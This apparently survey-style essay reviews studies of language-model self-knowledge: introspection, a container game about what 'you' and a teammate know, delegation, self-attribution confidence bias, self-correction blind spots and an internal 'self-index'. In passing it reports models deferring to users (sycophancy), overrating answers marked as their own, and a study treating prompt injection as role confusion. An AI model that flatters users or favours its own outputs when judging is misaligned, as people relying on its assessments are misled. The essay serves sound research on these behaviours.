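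Concept injection meets the first condition, so Singh and colleagues looked at what the models were detecting. They added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought on these trials too. Even when the models could answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, they couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. This suggests that they detect irregularity in general. It doesn't prove that they have no monitor, because a person can notice an intrusive thought without knowing where it came from. Singh and colleagues accept this, and criticize claims of a dedicated monitor like Nichols and Stich's, not Carruthers's or Byrne's accounts.

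On the one-faculty view, the model notices something odd and then interprets it, much as people make up reasons for what they did. This explains why it guesses "apple", and why it may attribute its own disturbance to another model. But defenders of a separate route can point out that the detection starts from a signal inside the network, not from anything in the text.

The results support Nichols and Stich less than they support other defenders of a separate route to self-knowledge. Nichols and Stich propose a mechanism that copies the content of a belief into a report, but the models mostly fail to report content. Proust's account fits the results better, because a feeling that something is wrong can affect what a model says without identifying the problem or whose problem it is.

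## Acting on one's own ignorance and on a teammate's

A model may detect a problem in its own state without treating the problem as its own, as when Qwen reported its injected thoughts as another model's. A more practical test of self-knowledge is whether a model acts when it lacks information, for example by asking for it. Ackerman's game, set in a room full of containers, tests this under the same rules for the character called "you" and for a teammate.

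### Ask, tell or pass

The model plays A, who is on the Blue team with B. C and D are on the Red team. A scenario starts with players in a room with empty containers, such as a bag, a box and a basket, each of which can hold one object. The text describes who moves objects and who enters or leaves the room, then specifies which player must name the contents of which container.

Before that player answers, the model takes one action. It can ask or tell someone what a container holds, or it can pass. Asking and telling each deduct 0.5 points, passing deducts nothing, and a right answer earns the answering player's team one point. Players may lie. Anyone in the room knows what happens there, while anyone outside learns only who enters or leaves. The rules also include a warning that if someone puts an object in a container while a player is out of the room, the text won't describe this to that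 player.

In one self scenario, C puts an apple in the box and you leave. After some time, you learn that you will have to say what is in the box. If *p* is the chance that the apple is still there, passing earns *p* points on average. Asking B, who stayed in the room and wants you to win, earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. Ackerman counts asking as the right move.

In one teammate scenario, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. You watch D move the apple to the box and put a ball in the bag. B will have to say what is in the bag. If you pass, B will say "apple" and your team will get nothing. If you tell B about the ball, your team will get one point and lose half a point for telling, so telling is right.

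| Who must answer | What happened | Points from passing | Points from asking or telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | You stayed | 1 | 0.5 |
| You | You left and B stayed | *p* | 0.5 |
| B | B stayed | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | B left and missed a change | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | B left and nothing changed | 1 | 0.5 |

Ackerman wrote 26 scenarios covering different combinations of who knew what, and showed each one ten times to 28 models. Ten people also played and had little difficulty with any of the tasks.

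### Good on the teammate, at chance on "you"

The 22 models that acted without written reasoning averaged 68% on the tasks about what the teammate knew. Ackerman ran two follow-up experiments on seven models that had done at least fairly well on some of the tasks. One experiment replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, but kept the rules and points. The other kept the story, but instead of choosing an action, the model gave a one-word answer to a question such as "Does B know for certain what the box currently contains?" The table shows the average percentage of correct responses. The last column leaves out one model that didn't keep to one-word answers.

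| What the model had to judge | Choosing an action | Choosing an action, with states listed | Answering a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether "you" know | 53 | 92 | 62 |
| Whether the teammate knows | 89 | 98 | 95 |
| Whether a teammate who left is still right | 64 | 97 | not reported |
| What a mistaken teammate believes | not tested | not tested | 99.7 |

The last row is the classic question about Sally. Five of the seven models scored exactly 50% when acting on their own knowledge, the score a model would get by passing every time. Scores on this task also didn't correlate with scores on any other task, although there was little variation in the scores.

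With the list of states, six of the seven models scored 100% on their own knowledge, while the seventh, DeepSeek V3.1, fell from 60% to 43%. So most of these models could act correctly on their ignorance once it was pointed out. But the list did the hardest part of the task for them. Where "you" had left the room, it gave the last known contents and added that things can happen while you are out. *PICTURE* (2026) uses a similar step as a prompting method, in which the model is told to identify which events a character knows about before answering. Ackerman's list didn't consistently help seven weaker models, which suggests that they also had trouble choosing the right action.

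Written reasoning also helped, and with it some models matched people even on the self task, which tested their own knowledge. But they may not have done this by tracking what "you" knew. On the tasks about other characters, models did worse when there were more changes in who knew what, but not when there were simply more events. Models that reasoned in writing showed no such effect on the self task, so they might have used a simpler method, such as checking whether "you" had left.

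The question format also addresses a possible flaw in the scoring. Asking is better than passing only if *p* is below 0.5, and the models aren't told how often players move things. A model that thought the apple was probably still there would be right to pass, even if it knew that it couldn't be sure. When the models were asked whether "you" know for certain, points no longer mattered, but they still averaged only 62%. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 scored above 70%, so their action scores probably do understate what they could recognise.

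### Whether the two tasks are equally hard

Models scored 89% on a teammate and 53% on "you", which counts against a single faculty that judges everybody's knowledge equally well. But the two tasks require different inferences. In the teammate task, the text described the change B had missed whenever the right action was to tell. The self task gave no such description whenever the right action was to ask, so the model had to remember that the others were still in the room, that they could have moved things, and that the rules would have hidden this from "you". The same faculty could therefore have done worse on the self task because it had much less information.

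Individual models' scores help show how far this explains the gap. GPT-5.2 got 98% both on whether the teammate knew and on whether a teammate who had left was still right. It seems to have judged by whether the text described a change after B left. If it applied the same rule to "you", it would pass every time, because the text never describes a change that "you" missed. It would then score 50%, which it did. Its results are therefore compatible with a single method for "you" and for teammates.

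Claude Opus 4.6's results are harder to explain this way. It also got 98% on whether the teammate knew, but only 60% on whether a teammate who had left was still right. The scenarios in which B missed a change count towards both scores, so Opus must have made nearly all its mistakes where B had left and nothing had changed, getting at least 23 of those 30 trials wrong. In an example Ackerman gives, B sees C put an orange in the bag and then leaves, and the model gives up half a point to tell B about the orange. Opus therefore seems to treat leaving the room as enough to make a teammate ignorant. That rule would have given it a perfect score on the self task, because "you" had left in every case where asking was right and had stayed in every case where passing was right, but it scored 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had a similar pattern of scores.

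This is the study's best evidence for a real difference between self and other, because a lack of described changes can't explain it. It isn't conclusive, because these models may just be more willing to tell a teammate something than to ask.

### The missing comparison

A better-matched test would have both "you" and B see the apple go into the box and then leave together, while C and D stay. The model would answer whether "you" know for certain what is in the box and whether B does. Both answers should be no, because the contents could have changed while the two were away. If the model answered no for B but yes for "you", it would be treating itself as a special case. If it answered yes for both, it would have a general problem with changes that nobody describes. In a control version, both players would stay, so both answers should be yes. Replacing "you" with "A" in the original self scenarios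 would also show whether the word "you" causes the difficulty. Ackerman reports neither comparison, and no later study appears to have made them.

Other work suggests that the gap depends on the type of task. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on stories in which nothing changes but there is a fact the character can't know. In one, Mark throws a stick for his dog, who finds an injured person out of Mark's sight. The model has to say whether Mark will look for his dog or call an ambulance. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 69% of the time and most models were close to 50%, while two people averaged 92%. Telling the models to pay attention to what the character knew raised their scores by about 15 percentage points on average.

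High scores on Ackerman's teammate task therefore don't mean that models are generally good at judging what other people know. But Mark's story isn't a matched test for the self task either, because in the story the model has to ignore something it has read, whereas in the self task it has to allow for something the text leaves out.

The difference between self and other can reverse. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had two copies of a model try to choose the same word from a list without communicating. In one game, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". If only the tailor knows who the other player is, the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, so both should choose "scalpel". Most of the 14 models coordinated this way only about 20% to 30% of the time, although Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always did. When models failed,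 their reasoning was mostly mistaken about what the partner knew, not about what they knew themselves.

The prompt in this game tells each player outright what they don't know, much like Ackerman's list of states. Both results suggest that models can use a stated fact about their own ignorance, and that they struggle in the container game because they have to work out what they don't know. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro classified the mistakes, and Rocca and colleagues had not yet formally checked how well its labels agreed with people's. They also found many games in which a model described both players' knowledge correctly and still chose the wrong word.

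### "I" and "you" in written reasoning

Models that reasoned in writing tended to do worse on the self task if they called the player "you" in their reasoning, and better if they wrote "I". This held only up to a point, because the reasoning that used "I" the most often consisted of repeated claims that the player knew the answer.

Two examples from DeepSeek-R1 suggest why the wording might matter. In one, the model writes in the first person that it left the room and that others could have moved the stapler without it seeing, then asks B. In the other, it summarises the scenario in the second person, reasons that nothing happened after "you" left because the text describes nothing, and passes. That reasoning would be reasonable for someone solving a puzzle who assumes the story is complete, but it gives "you" the reader's view. Writing "I" may encourage the model to reason from the player's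 view instead.

A model may also write "I" because it has already taken up the player's position, and models that tend to write "I" may be better at the game for other reasons. To find out whether the wording itself helps, researchers would have to make the same model begin its reasoning with "I" in some runs and without it in others.

In a third example, DeepSeek-R1 writes in the first person that it can't be certain the brick is still in the bag, works out that asking would leave half a point, and decides to risk passing. The game counts this as a failure of self-knowledge, although the model's reasoning acknowledged the uncertainty before it chose to pass.

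Experiments that do control the point of view give no reason to expect that taking a first-person view generally helps models. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models judged whether an argument would change somebody's mind, either by playing that person or as an observer. As observers, they predicted more resistance to persuasion, and the argument's features influenced their judgements in a more human way in most respects.

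Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models speak as game characters. In one scene, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. When a companion asked what the mechanics had said, models often mentioned the mirror. Across 11 open models, replies contained the hidden fact 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. But when Zhang asked out of character, ten of the 11 models nearly always said correctly that the character couldn't understand the mechanics. Models revealed the hidden fact almost as often when writing the character's line in the role of the scene's author. Speaking as a character in the first person therefore doesn't by itself limit a model to what the character knows.

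### Delegating questions about stored facts

The container game tests what the character "you" knows, not the model's stored knowledge. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, had already tested whether models act on what they know from training. That paper is the full study of the game mentioned earlier, in which a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate. The model first sees 50 questions and which of them the teammate got right. It then makes this choice for each new question, trying to maximize the team's score.

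The measure was the correlation between whether a model answered a question in the game and whether it had answered it correctly beforehand, controlling for surface cues. These cues included the question's topic and length and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models showed a significant correlation on some of the four question sets, but no correlation exceeded 0.3.

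That figure partly reflects how poorly the models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. So Ackerman also compared the decisions with how uncertain the model had been, using the entropy of the probabilities it gave to the possible answers:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If a model gives each of four answers a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits. If it gives one answer 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. The correlation between the best model's decisions and its earlier entropy was nearly 0.5, again after allowing for surface cues. In a version of the test where models only chose whether to answer or delegate, most of the models tested still showed the effect, though it was smaller. This makes it less likely that the result came from possible answers competing with the option to delegate.

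Surface cues often predicted the decisions at least as well as entropy did, as one would expect if models judge themselves partly by how hard a question is for anybody. The models also used the cues badly, since nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation marked questions on which the models did better than usual. For example, several models tended to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were relatively good at them.

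Almost all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but this isn't a fair comparison between self and other. A model could judge the teammate by the teammate's overall score on the first 50 questions, while it had to judge itself question by question. Some models rarely delegated even to a teammate who had got every question right. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat both its own score and its teammate's, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

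A second game tested whether models could anticipate a particular answer. Ackerman showed a model a question it had answered before, told it that its answer had been wrong, and asked for a different one without showing it the original. To succeed, it had to work out what it would have said and avoid it. In a neutral version, the prompt said only that the answer had been lost. The score compares how often the model changed its answer in the two versions:

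$$\text{score} = \frac{c_{\text{wrong}} - c_{\text{lost}}}{1 - c_{\text{lost}}}$$

A model that changed 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game would score 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5, which is about what the best models scored. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did better in the game than in the neutral version on both multiple-choice sets in a way that random guessing, picking implausible answers or added noise couldn't explain. Even so, models were more likely to change answers they had been unsure of. A model that reliably predicted its own answer should have found its confident answers the easiest to avoid.

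Newer models were generally better at delegating, but how well a model judged what "you" know was unrelated to its release date or general ability. A model can therefore make some use of its uncertainty about facts from training and still act as if "you" had seen everything in the room.

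## How marking a message as the model's own changes its judgement

In the container game, models may have used a separate method for "you", or the same method for both "you" and the teammate, but with a bias. The game couldn't show which, because the text gave different information about each. A simpler experiment, which is another form of third-person control, keeps the text the same and changes only who appears to have written it.

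If a model judges itself exactly as it judges others, it should assess a text the same way whoever is supposed to have written it. This prediction can be called *strict parity*. But the writer's identity is sometimes evidence, since a historian's date for a treaty deserves more confidence than a child's. A difference in assessment therefore counts against strict parity only if the model gives the writer's identity more weight than it deserves.

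### The same answer in two places

To make this comparison, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues proposed all four options for each exam question, one at a time, in either the assistant's turn or the user's, so the models also judged answers they would never have chosen. They measured confidence using P(True), by asking the model for a percentage, and by asking it to pick one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers between 0 and 1.

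| How they measured confidence | Average rise in the assistant's turn (points) | Smallest and largest rise among the six models | Average rise in calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.0 and 31.2 | 0.098 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 1.5 and 35.4 | 0.179 |
| Phrase | 26.8 | 2.5 and 46.1 | 0.261 |

All six models were more confident in the assistant's answers on every measure, although the larger Llama model hardly changed when it had to state a percentage or pick a phrase. GPT-5.2's confidence rose by about 8, 11 and 22 points. The effect persisted but was usually smaller on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions, and exam questions without listed options.

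The worse calibration is weaker evidence of poorer judgement than it seems. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between about 135% and 243% for answers in the user's turn, depending on the measure, and between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn. Since the models were already overconfident in the user's turn, any general rise in confidence would increase the calibration error, even if they remained just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

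### Consistency, deference or chat format

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues think the models assume their own consistency. A model treats an answer in the assistant's turn as one it chose, and it would presumably have chosen something else if it had been unsure. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but the researchers inserted the answers, three quarters of which were wrong.

They contrast this with deference to users, often called *sycophancy*, which should have made the models more confident in the user's answers. The result shows that deference wasn't the stronger influence, but the models may still have deferred somewhat.

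A third possibility is that the chat format causes the difference. The researchers asked for a percentage or phrase for "your answer" in a separate message when the answer was in the assistant's turn, but asked about "the answer" in the same message when it was in the user's turn. The assistant's turns in chat training also mostly contain good answers, so a network could learn that text in this position tends to be right without having to assess its own reliability.

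Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) provide a check on these explanations in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city. They then repeated the question, either showing the model's earlier answer or replacing it with "xx". On some trials they added advice from a fictitious second model and stated that model's supposed accuracy. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the earlier answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. With no advice, Gemma's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy when the earlier answer was hidden, but was 21 points too high when it was visible.

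In an easier task, the researchers replaced Gemma's correct answer with a wrong one, and Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't just copying. The effect also persisted with invented cities, where the prompt also contained all the facts needed to answer. This suggests Gemma wasn't simply relying on text in the prompt over stored knowledge.

The most relevant test attributed the earlier answer to another model of similar size. Gemma now changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference. An answer from a similar model should be about as good a clue as Gemma's own, so under strict parity the two should have had similar effects. The lack of an effect here supports the consistency explanation over a general tendency to stick with any visible answer.

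Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% sure of an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. Its confidence in its original answer should become:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

When Gemma's answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence, on average, about 2.6 times as much as it should have under this rule, while agreeing advice changed it by about the right amount. The same model can therefore favour its own answer and give in too easily when someone disagrees. Which tendency is stronger may depend on whether the prompt contains a disagreement, and the prompts in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment did not.

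### Correcting the same mistake

Role also affects whether models correct mistakes. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in either the user's message or the start of the assistant's reply, then checked whether the model still reached the right final answer. The measure compares the two success rates:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{error in the assistant's turn})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

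A model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's turn and 28% of errors in the assistant's turn has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that didn't write out their reasoning. These models often had the knowledge to correct an error but didn't use it when the error was in the assistant's turn.

However, the two conditions also differ in that the model has to write a reply after a user's mistake but can just stop after a mistake in its own turn. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate the role from the position in the conversation, and claims only that role matters, not authorship.

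Much of the effect seems to come from training. Tsui found that typical chat-training examples contain no words like "wait" or "however", which often introduce a correction. Training one small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Models that reason in writing had little or no blind spot. This supports the chat-format explanation, because a model trained on few examples of the assistant correcting itself may continue without a correction, regardless of how confident it is.

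Inside two small models from the Llama and Qwen families, Tsui also found a direction in the activations that represented the difference between the user and assistant roles. Steering towards the user's side made the models correct more of the errors in the assistant's turn, and a direction found on one set of problems worked on others. Random directions generally had little effect at moderate strengths. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% across the 14 models. In the two small models, this barely moved the activations along the role direction, so the word must work mainly through a different mechanism.

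A model may detect an error without mentioning it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) took a wrong claim from the assistant's reasoning and repeated it as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, the most effective of these roles increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repetition may explain part of the increase, because the comparison condition didn't repeat the claim. But even in that condition, the models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, which suggests that the role affects whether a model objects to an error more than whether it can find one.

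### A mark inside the network

A message's role can affect a model's judgement only if the network represents whose turn the message belongs to. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, looked for such a representation in 25 open models from 14 developers. They wrote 150 short, neutral texts, such as a description of a ledger page, and placed each one in an assistant message, a user message or a system message, which usually contains a developer's instructions. They use the term *self-index* for a representation that distinguishes the assistant's version from the others.

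At each layer, they measured the distances between the activations for the three versions of a text and calculated a ratio:

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

Here *D* is the distance between two versions, and A, U and S stand for assistant, user and system. If the user and system versions are 2 units apart and each is 8 units from the assistant's version, the ratio is 0.25. The researchers calculated equivalent ratios for the other two roles. They counted a layer as carrying the mark if the assistant's ratio was the lowest for at least 80% of the test texts. To have a self-index, a model needed at least one such layer after the first third of the network.

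They also asked the models, "Who wrote the message before this question?" A model passed if it answered "you" at least ten percentage points more often for assistant messages than for messages in either of the other two roles.

| | Recognised assistant messages as its own | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Had a self-index | 7 | 6 |
| Had no self-index | 0 | 12 |

If the two properties were unrelated, the chance that all seven models that passed would be among the 13 with a self-index is:

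$$\binom{13}{7} \bigg/ \binom{25}{7} \approx 0.004$$

This treats the models as independent, although several come from the same families. The passes also varied widely in quality. After written reasoning, gpt-oss-120b claimed 97% of the assistant messages as its own, while EXAONE-4.0.1-32B claimed only 17%.

A further complication is that the chat formats of all seven models that passed add something to assistant messages besides the role name, such as an empty section for reasoning. When the researchers removed this section for Qwen3.8-27B in the mode without written reasoning, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. With written reasoning, the model still identified 63% of the messages as its own. Extra formatting isn't always necessary, since Gemma-4-31B, whose format adds none, passed when the message answered a user's request instead of opening the conversation.

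### Editing the mark

Li and colleagues then tested whether six of the models that passed used the mark. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of the same text differed most. They replaced an assistant message's values along these directions with those from the user version and left its other activations unchanged. The models then answered "you" at most 7% of the time. The reverse edit made them answer "you" for some user messages, although the size of this effect varied greatly. Changing eight random directions had much less effect than removing the mark.

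The edits also changed what some models did in a guessing game where they were not asked who wrote anything. One player picks a secret number and the other guesses it. The model sees a message whose writer claims to have picked the number. It should wait for a guess if this is an assistant message and make a guess if it is a user message. Removing the mark from the assistant message changed gpt-oss-120b from always waiting to never waiting. Some edits had no effect on other models, but none changed their behaviour in the direction opposite to the one expected.

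Under every edit, the models still reported the last number in the message and multiplied two unrelated numbers with at least 93% accuracy. The mark therefore affected answers that depended on whose message it was, without noticeably damaging the models' reading or arithmetic.

Neither study shows that the self-index causes the rise in confidence, because the researchers in one didn't ask the models for their confidence, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't look inside the models. Tsui's steering experiment comes closest to showing this, but it measured correction rather than confidence.

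### One judgement with an ownership term

These results suggest a possibility between strict parity and separate machinery. A model might assess every answer by the same process while a mark of ownership shifts the result:

$$\text{score} = \text{content} + \text{ownership}$$

*Content* is how good the answer seems to the model, whoever wrote it. *Ownership* is a fixed amount added to answers in the assistant's turn, and it is zero for everyone else's. Li and colleagues describe the activations in a similar way. They treat those for an assistant message as roughly *c* + *u*, where *c* represents the content and *u* is the self-index. If a later part of the network reads the activations by taking a weighted sum, with weights *w*, the result is:

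$$w \cdot (c + u) = w \cdot c + w \cdot u$$

The mark makes no difference if *w* · *u* is zero, as would be roughly true for a question about the last number in a message. If *w* · *u* is positive for judgements of correctness, the same text scores higher when it appears in the assistant's turn.

Suppose a right answer has a content score of 0.5, a wrong one has −0.5, and marking an answer as the model's own adds 1.5. A score *s* becomes a confidence of 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), so a score of zero means 50%.

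| Answer | Content | Ownership | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's, right | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| User's, wrong | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Assistant's, right | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Assistant's, wrong | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 73% |

The two roles overlap because of the content column. The model ranks right answers above wrong ones equally well in both roles, a probe for content would work in both, and damage to the process that assesses content would impair both. The ownership column creates the asymmetry. If half the answers are right, the model's average confidence matches the accuracy of the user's answers but is about 30 points too high for the assistant's. The model is also more confident in the assistant's wrong answer than in the user's right one, so if the four cases are equally common, the AUC is 1 within each role but 0.75 when the roles are mixed.

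If marking a message as the model's own changes how the model judges it, strict parity is false. Carruthers's one-faculty view could still be true, and so could the broader idea that a single process assesses everyone's answers.

Ownership can also be negative. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had copies of a model answer a question, see another copy's answer and then answer again. When two copies disagreed, the researchers measured how often a copy switched to the other's answer minus how often it kept its own. They split this gap into two parts:

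$$\text{gap} = \frac{(b_{\text{peer}} - b_{\text{self}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{self}})}{\text{total}}$$

Here *b* is how strongly the copy already believed each answer, and *w* is the extra weight an answer gets from being labelled as the peer's or the copy's own. The total is the sum of the copy's belief in all possible answers, including these weights. Across many disagreements between identical copies, the differences in belief should roughly cancel out, leaving the effect of the labels. For Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions, the gap was 0.608 with labels and 0.024 without them. The labels favoured the peer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test, which fits Gemma's overreaction to opposing advice.

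### Where the simple sum fails

Marking a message as the model's own does not always raise its confidence by the same amount. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that confidence in some wrong answers rose from nearly zero when the answer was in the user's turn to as much as 60% when it was in the assistant's, far more than the average rise.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when models rated code. Models rated their own code higher when it was in the assistant's turn than when it was in the user's, especially if the code was wrong. In one comparison, this reduced the AUC from 0.99 to about 0.9. Adding a constant to every score within one role doesn't change their order, so it can't by itself reduce the AUC for that role. A rating scale that stops at 10 could explain part of the drop, because ratings of good code have little room to rise.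 But the bias mostly disappeared when another model had written the code, even in the assistant's turn. The size of the ownership term therefore seems to depend on the text, perhaps because a model responds to features typical of its own writing. A multiple-choice answer has almost no style, which may be why its position alone was enough to change the model's judgement in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment.

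Telling models that they had written the code had little effect, whereas in the Gemma experiment, the bias vanished once the model was told that another model had given the answer. The format might already mark a message as the model's own, so that naming another author cancels the mark, while a statement of authorship isn't enough to create one. Differences between the models and tasks could also explain the contrast.

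Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models can internally represent text in a user's message as their own reasoning if it is written in that style, even though the message is labelled as the user's. What researchers call a mark of the model's own role may therefore combine the message's label with its style.

A message marked as the model's own wasn't necessarily written by the model. Li and colleagues wrote the test texts themselves, so when a model identified one as its own, it was relying on the role assigned in the conversation rather than on any memory of writing the text. Applications can also put text in the assistant's turn that no model produced. A model can recognise such text as "mine" without access to stored knowledge or to how the answer was produced.

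The additive pattern also doesn't prove that a single process assesses both kinds of answer. Two separate processes that had learned the same facts could produce the four confidence levels in the table if one of them was biased upwards.

Neither Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested belief tracking. If a user says that a treaty dates from 1658, a model can judge that the date is wrong without considering what the user believes or has had the chance to learn. Both answers in the confidence experiment require a judgement about the treaty. An ownership term could shift that judgement without affecting how the model works out where Sally will look for her marble.

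## Whether models read their own knowledge into other people

Besides favouring answers marked as its own, a model might assume that other people know what it knows. Simulation theory says people estimate what others know from what they know themselves. If a model does the same, its mistakes about what others know should be biased towards its own knowledge.

Wrongly predicting that someone knows the truth is weaker evidence that a model is reading its own knowledge into them, because most of what a model has learned is true. A model might expect a student to get a question right because it learned in training that most students do. The most useful cases would be facts that one model knows and a similar model doesn't.

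### Starting from oneself

The psychologist Raymond Nickerson argued in 1999 that people start by assuming that others know what they know, then adjust as they learn about the particular person. This is often sensible, since a question that one person finds hard will probably be hard for others too. It becomes a bias when people adjust too little.

In *Differentiating Mental Models of Self and Others*, Kumar, Smyth and Steyvers (2023) tested a mathematical version of this idea. They had 128 people identify animals in photographs, in 16 sets of 12. After each set, participants estimated how many they and another person had each got right. The other person had been among the 16 best or 16 worst performers in an earlier experiment. Half of the participants then learned both scores.

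Participants who didn't learn the scores gave estimates for the other person that closely followed their estimates for themselves. Those who did learn them could tell good performers from bad ones within a few sets, but they still expected the other person to do worse on sets that they had found hard themselves. In the model that fitted these estimates best, the other person's chance of getting a picture right is:

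$$p_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + \delta - d)}}$$

Here *a* is how able the participant thinks they are, *d* is how hard the set seemed to them, and δ is how much more able the other person is than the participant. The participant first guesses that δ is zero, then revises that guess after each new score.

For example, suppose you think you got 6 of the 12 birds right. To keep the arithmetic simple, allow only three possibilities for Akira, who on a set this hard would average 3 if worse than you, 6 if equally good, and 9 if better. You start by giving these probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, then learn that Akira got 9. A better Akira is about 4.8 times as likely to score 9 as an equally good one, so your estimate moves:

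| What you know about Akira | Chance that Akira is equally good | Chance that Akira is better | Score you expect on another equally hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 25% | 6.0 |
| Scored 9 once | 29% | 71% | 8.1 |
| Scored 9 twice | 8% | 92% | 8.8 |

After one score, you still expect about a point less than Akira got, because your starting assumption pulls the estimate towards your own score. Your sense of how hard a set is also affects what you expect of Akira. If the third set seemed easier and you expected to get 9 yourself, you would expect Akira to get about 10.7.

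Kumar and colleagues compared this model with one in which people assume the other person is exactly like them and another in which they estimate the other person from scratch. The adjusting model's average squared error was 8.9, compared with 10.6 and 16.0 for the other two. The margins of error for 8.9 and 10.6 overlap, but only the adjusting model reproduced both the link to people's own scores and the separation of good performers from bad. Bang and colleagues didn't test a model of this kind.

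The from-scratch model was at a disadvantage, however, because it couldn't use how hard a new set looked. Anyone can see that four wading birds look alike without consulting their own performance. Trivia experiments by Jonathan Tullis, which Kumar and colleagues also model, give better evidence that people draw on their own experience. People's estimates of how many others would know an answer followed their own performance more closely if they had to answer the question first. They also expected fewer people to know the answers that they themselves had taken longer to produce.

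People who judge others by starting from themselves can still give others a different score. Don Moore and Paul Healy found that people tend to think they did worse than others on hard quizzes and better than others on easy ones. Someone who expected both themselves and a stranger to score 5 out of 10, and then found the quiz very hard, might lower their own estimate to 2 and the stranger's to 3. They lower the stranger's estimate less because they know less about the stranger.

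### Judging what students find hard

Language models answer most exam questions correctly. If they estimate what students know by starting from their own knowledge and adjusting too little, they should rate exams as easier than students find them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of more than 4,000 questions from a US medical licensing exam, Cambridge reading tests and the SAT, a US college admission test. The researchers knew which questions were hard because real students had already answered them.

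They also had the models take the tests and used their mistakes to work out how hard each question was for models as a group. The table shows how well the ratings and the mistakes matched the students' order of difficulty, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. The last column covers the third of questions that students found hardest.

| Exam | Models' ratings (average) | Models' mistakes | Hardest questions that about 90% of models or more got right |
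|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.13 | 70% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.30 | 0.31 | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.30 | 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.39 | 32% |

On average, the models' own mistakes were about as poor a guide to students' difficulties as their ratings were. Li and colleagues conclude that the mistakes are an even worse guide, but this is true only in comparison with the better models' ratings. More capable models didn't always give better ratings. GPT-4.1 had the highest average correlation, 0.44, while GPT-5's was 0.34.

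The advanced models' ratings clustered at the easy end of the scale, as projection predicts. But projection also predicts that a model will rate the questions it gets wrong as harder than the ones it gets right, and this hardly happened. Models' difficulty ratings identified their own mistakes with an average AUC of only 0.56. GPT-5 had the highest, at 0.67.

The researchers interpret this as a lack of self-knowledge, but a model could know which questions it was likely to fail and not use that knowledge when rating their difficulty. The models also saw the correct answer when they rated each question, but not when they took the test. People who have just read an answer often can't tell whether they would have known it, and a similar effect may have weakened the link between the models' ratings and their mistakes.

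Overall, the ratings look more like the product of a separate, poor model of students than of projection on each question. The models' ratings agreed with one another more than with the students' results, perhaps because the models had learned the same rough idea of what makes a question look hard. The low ratings could come from that shared idea or from a failure to allow for students knowing less. A better test would use questions on which the models' results differed. If GPT-4o tended to rate questions as easier than other models did when it was one of the few to answer them correctly, that would be evidence of projection. Li and colleagues don't report this comparison.

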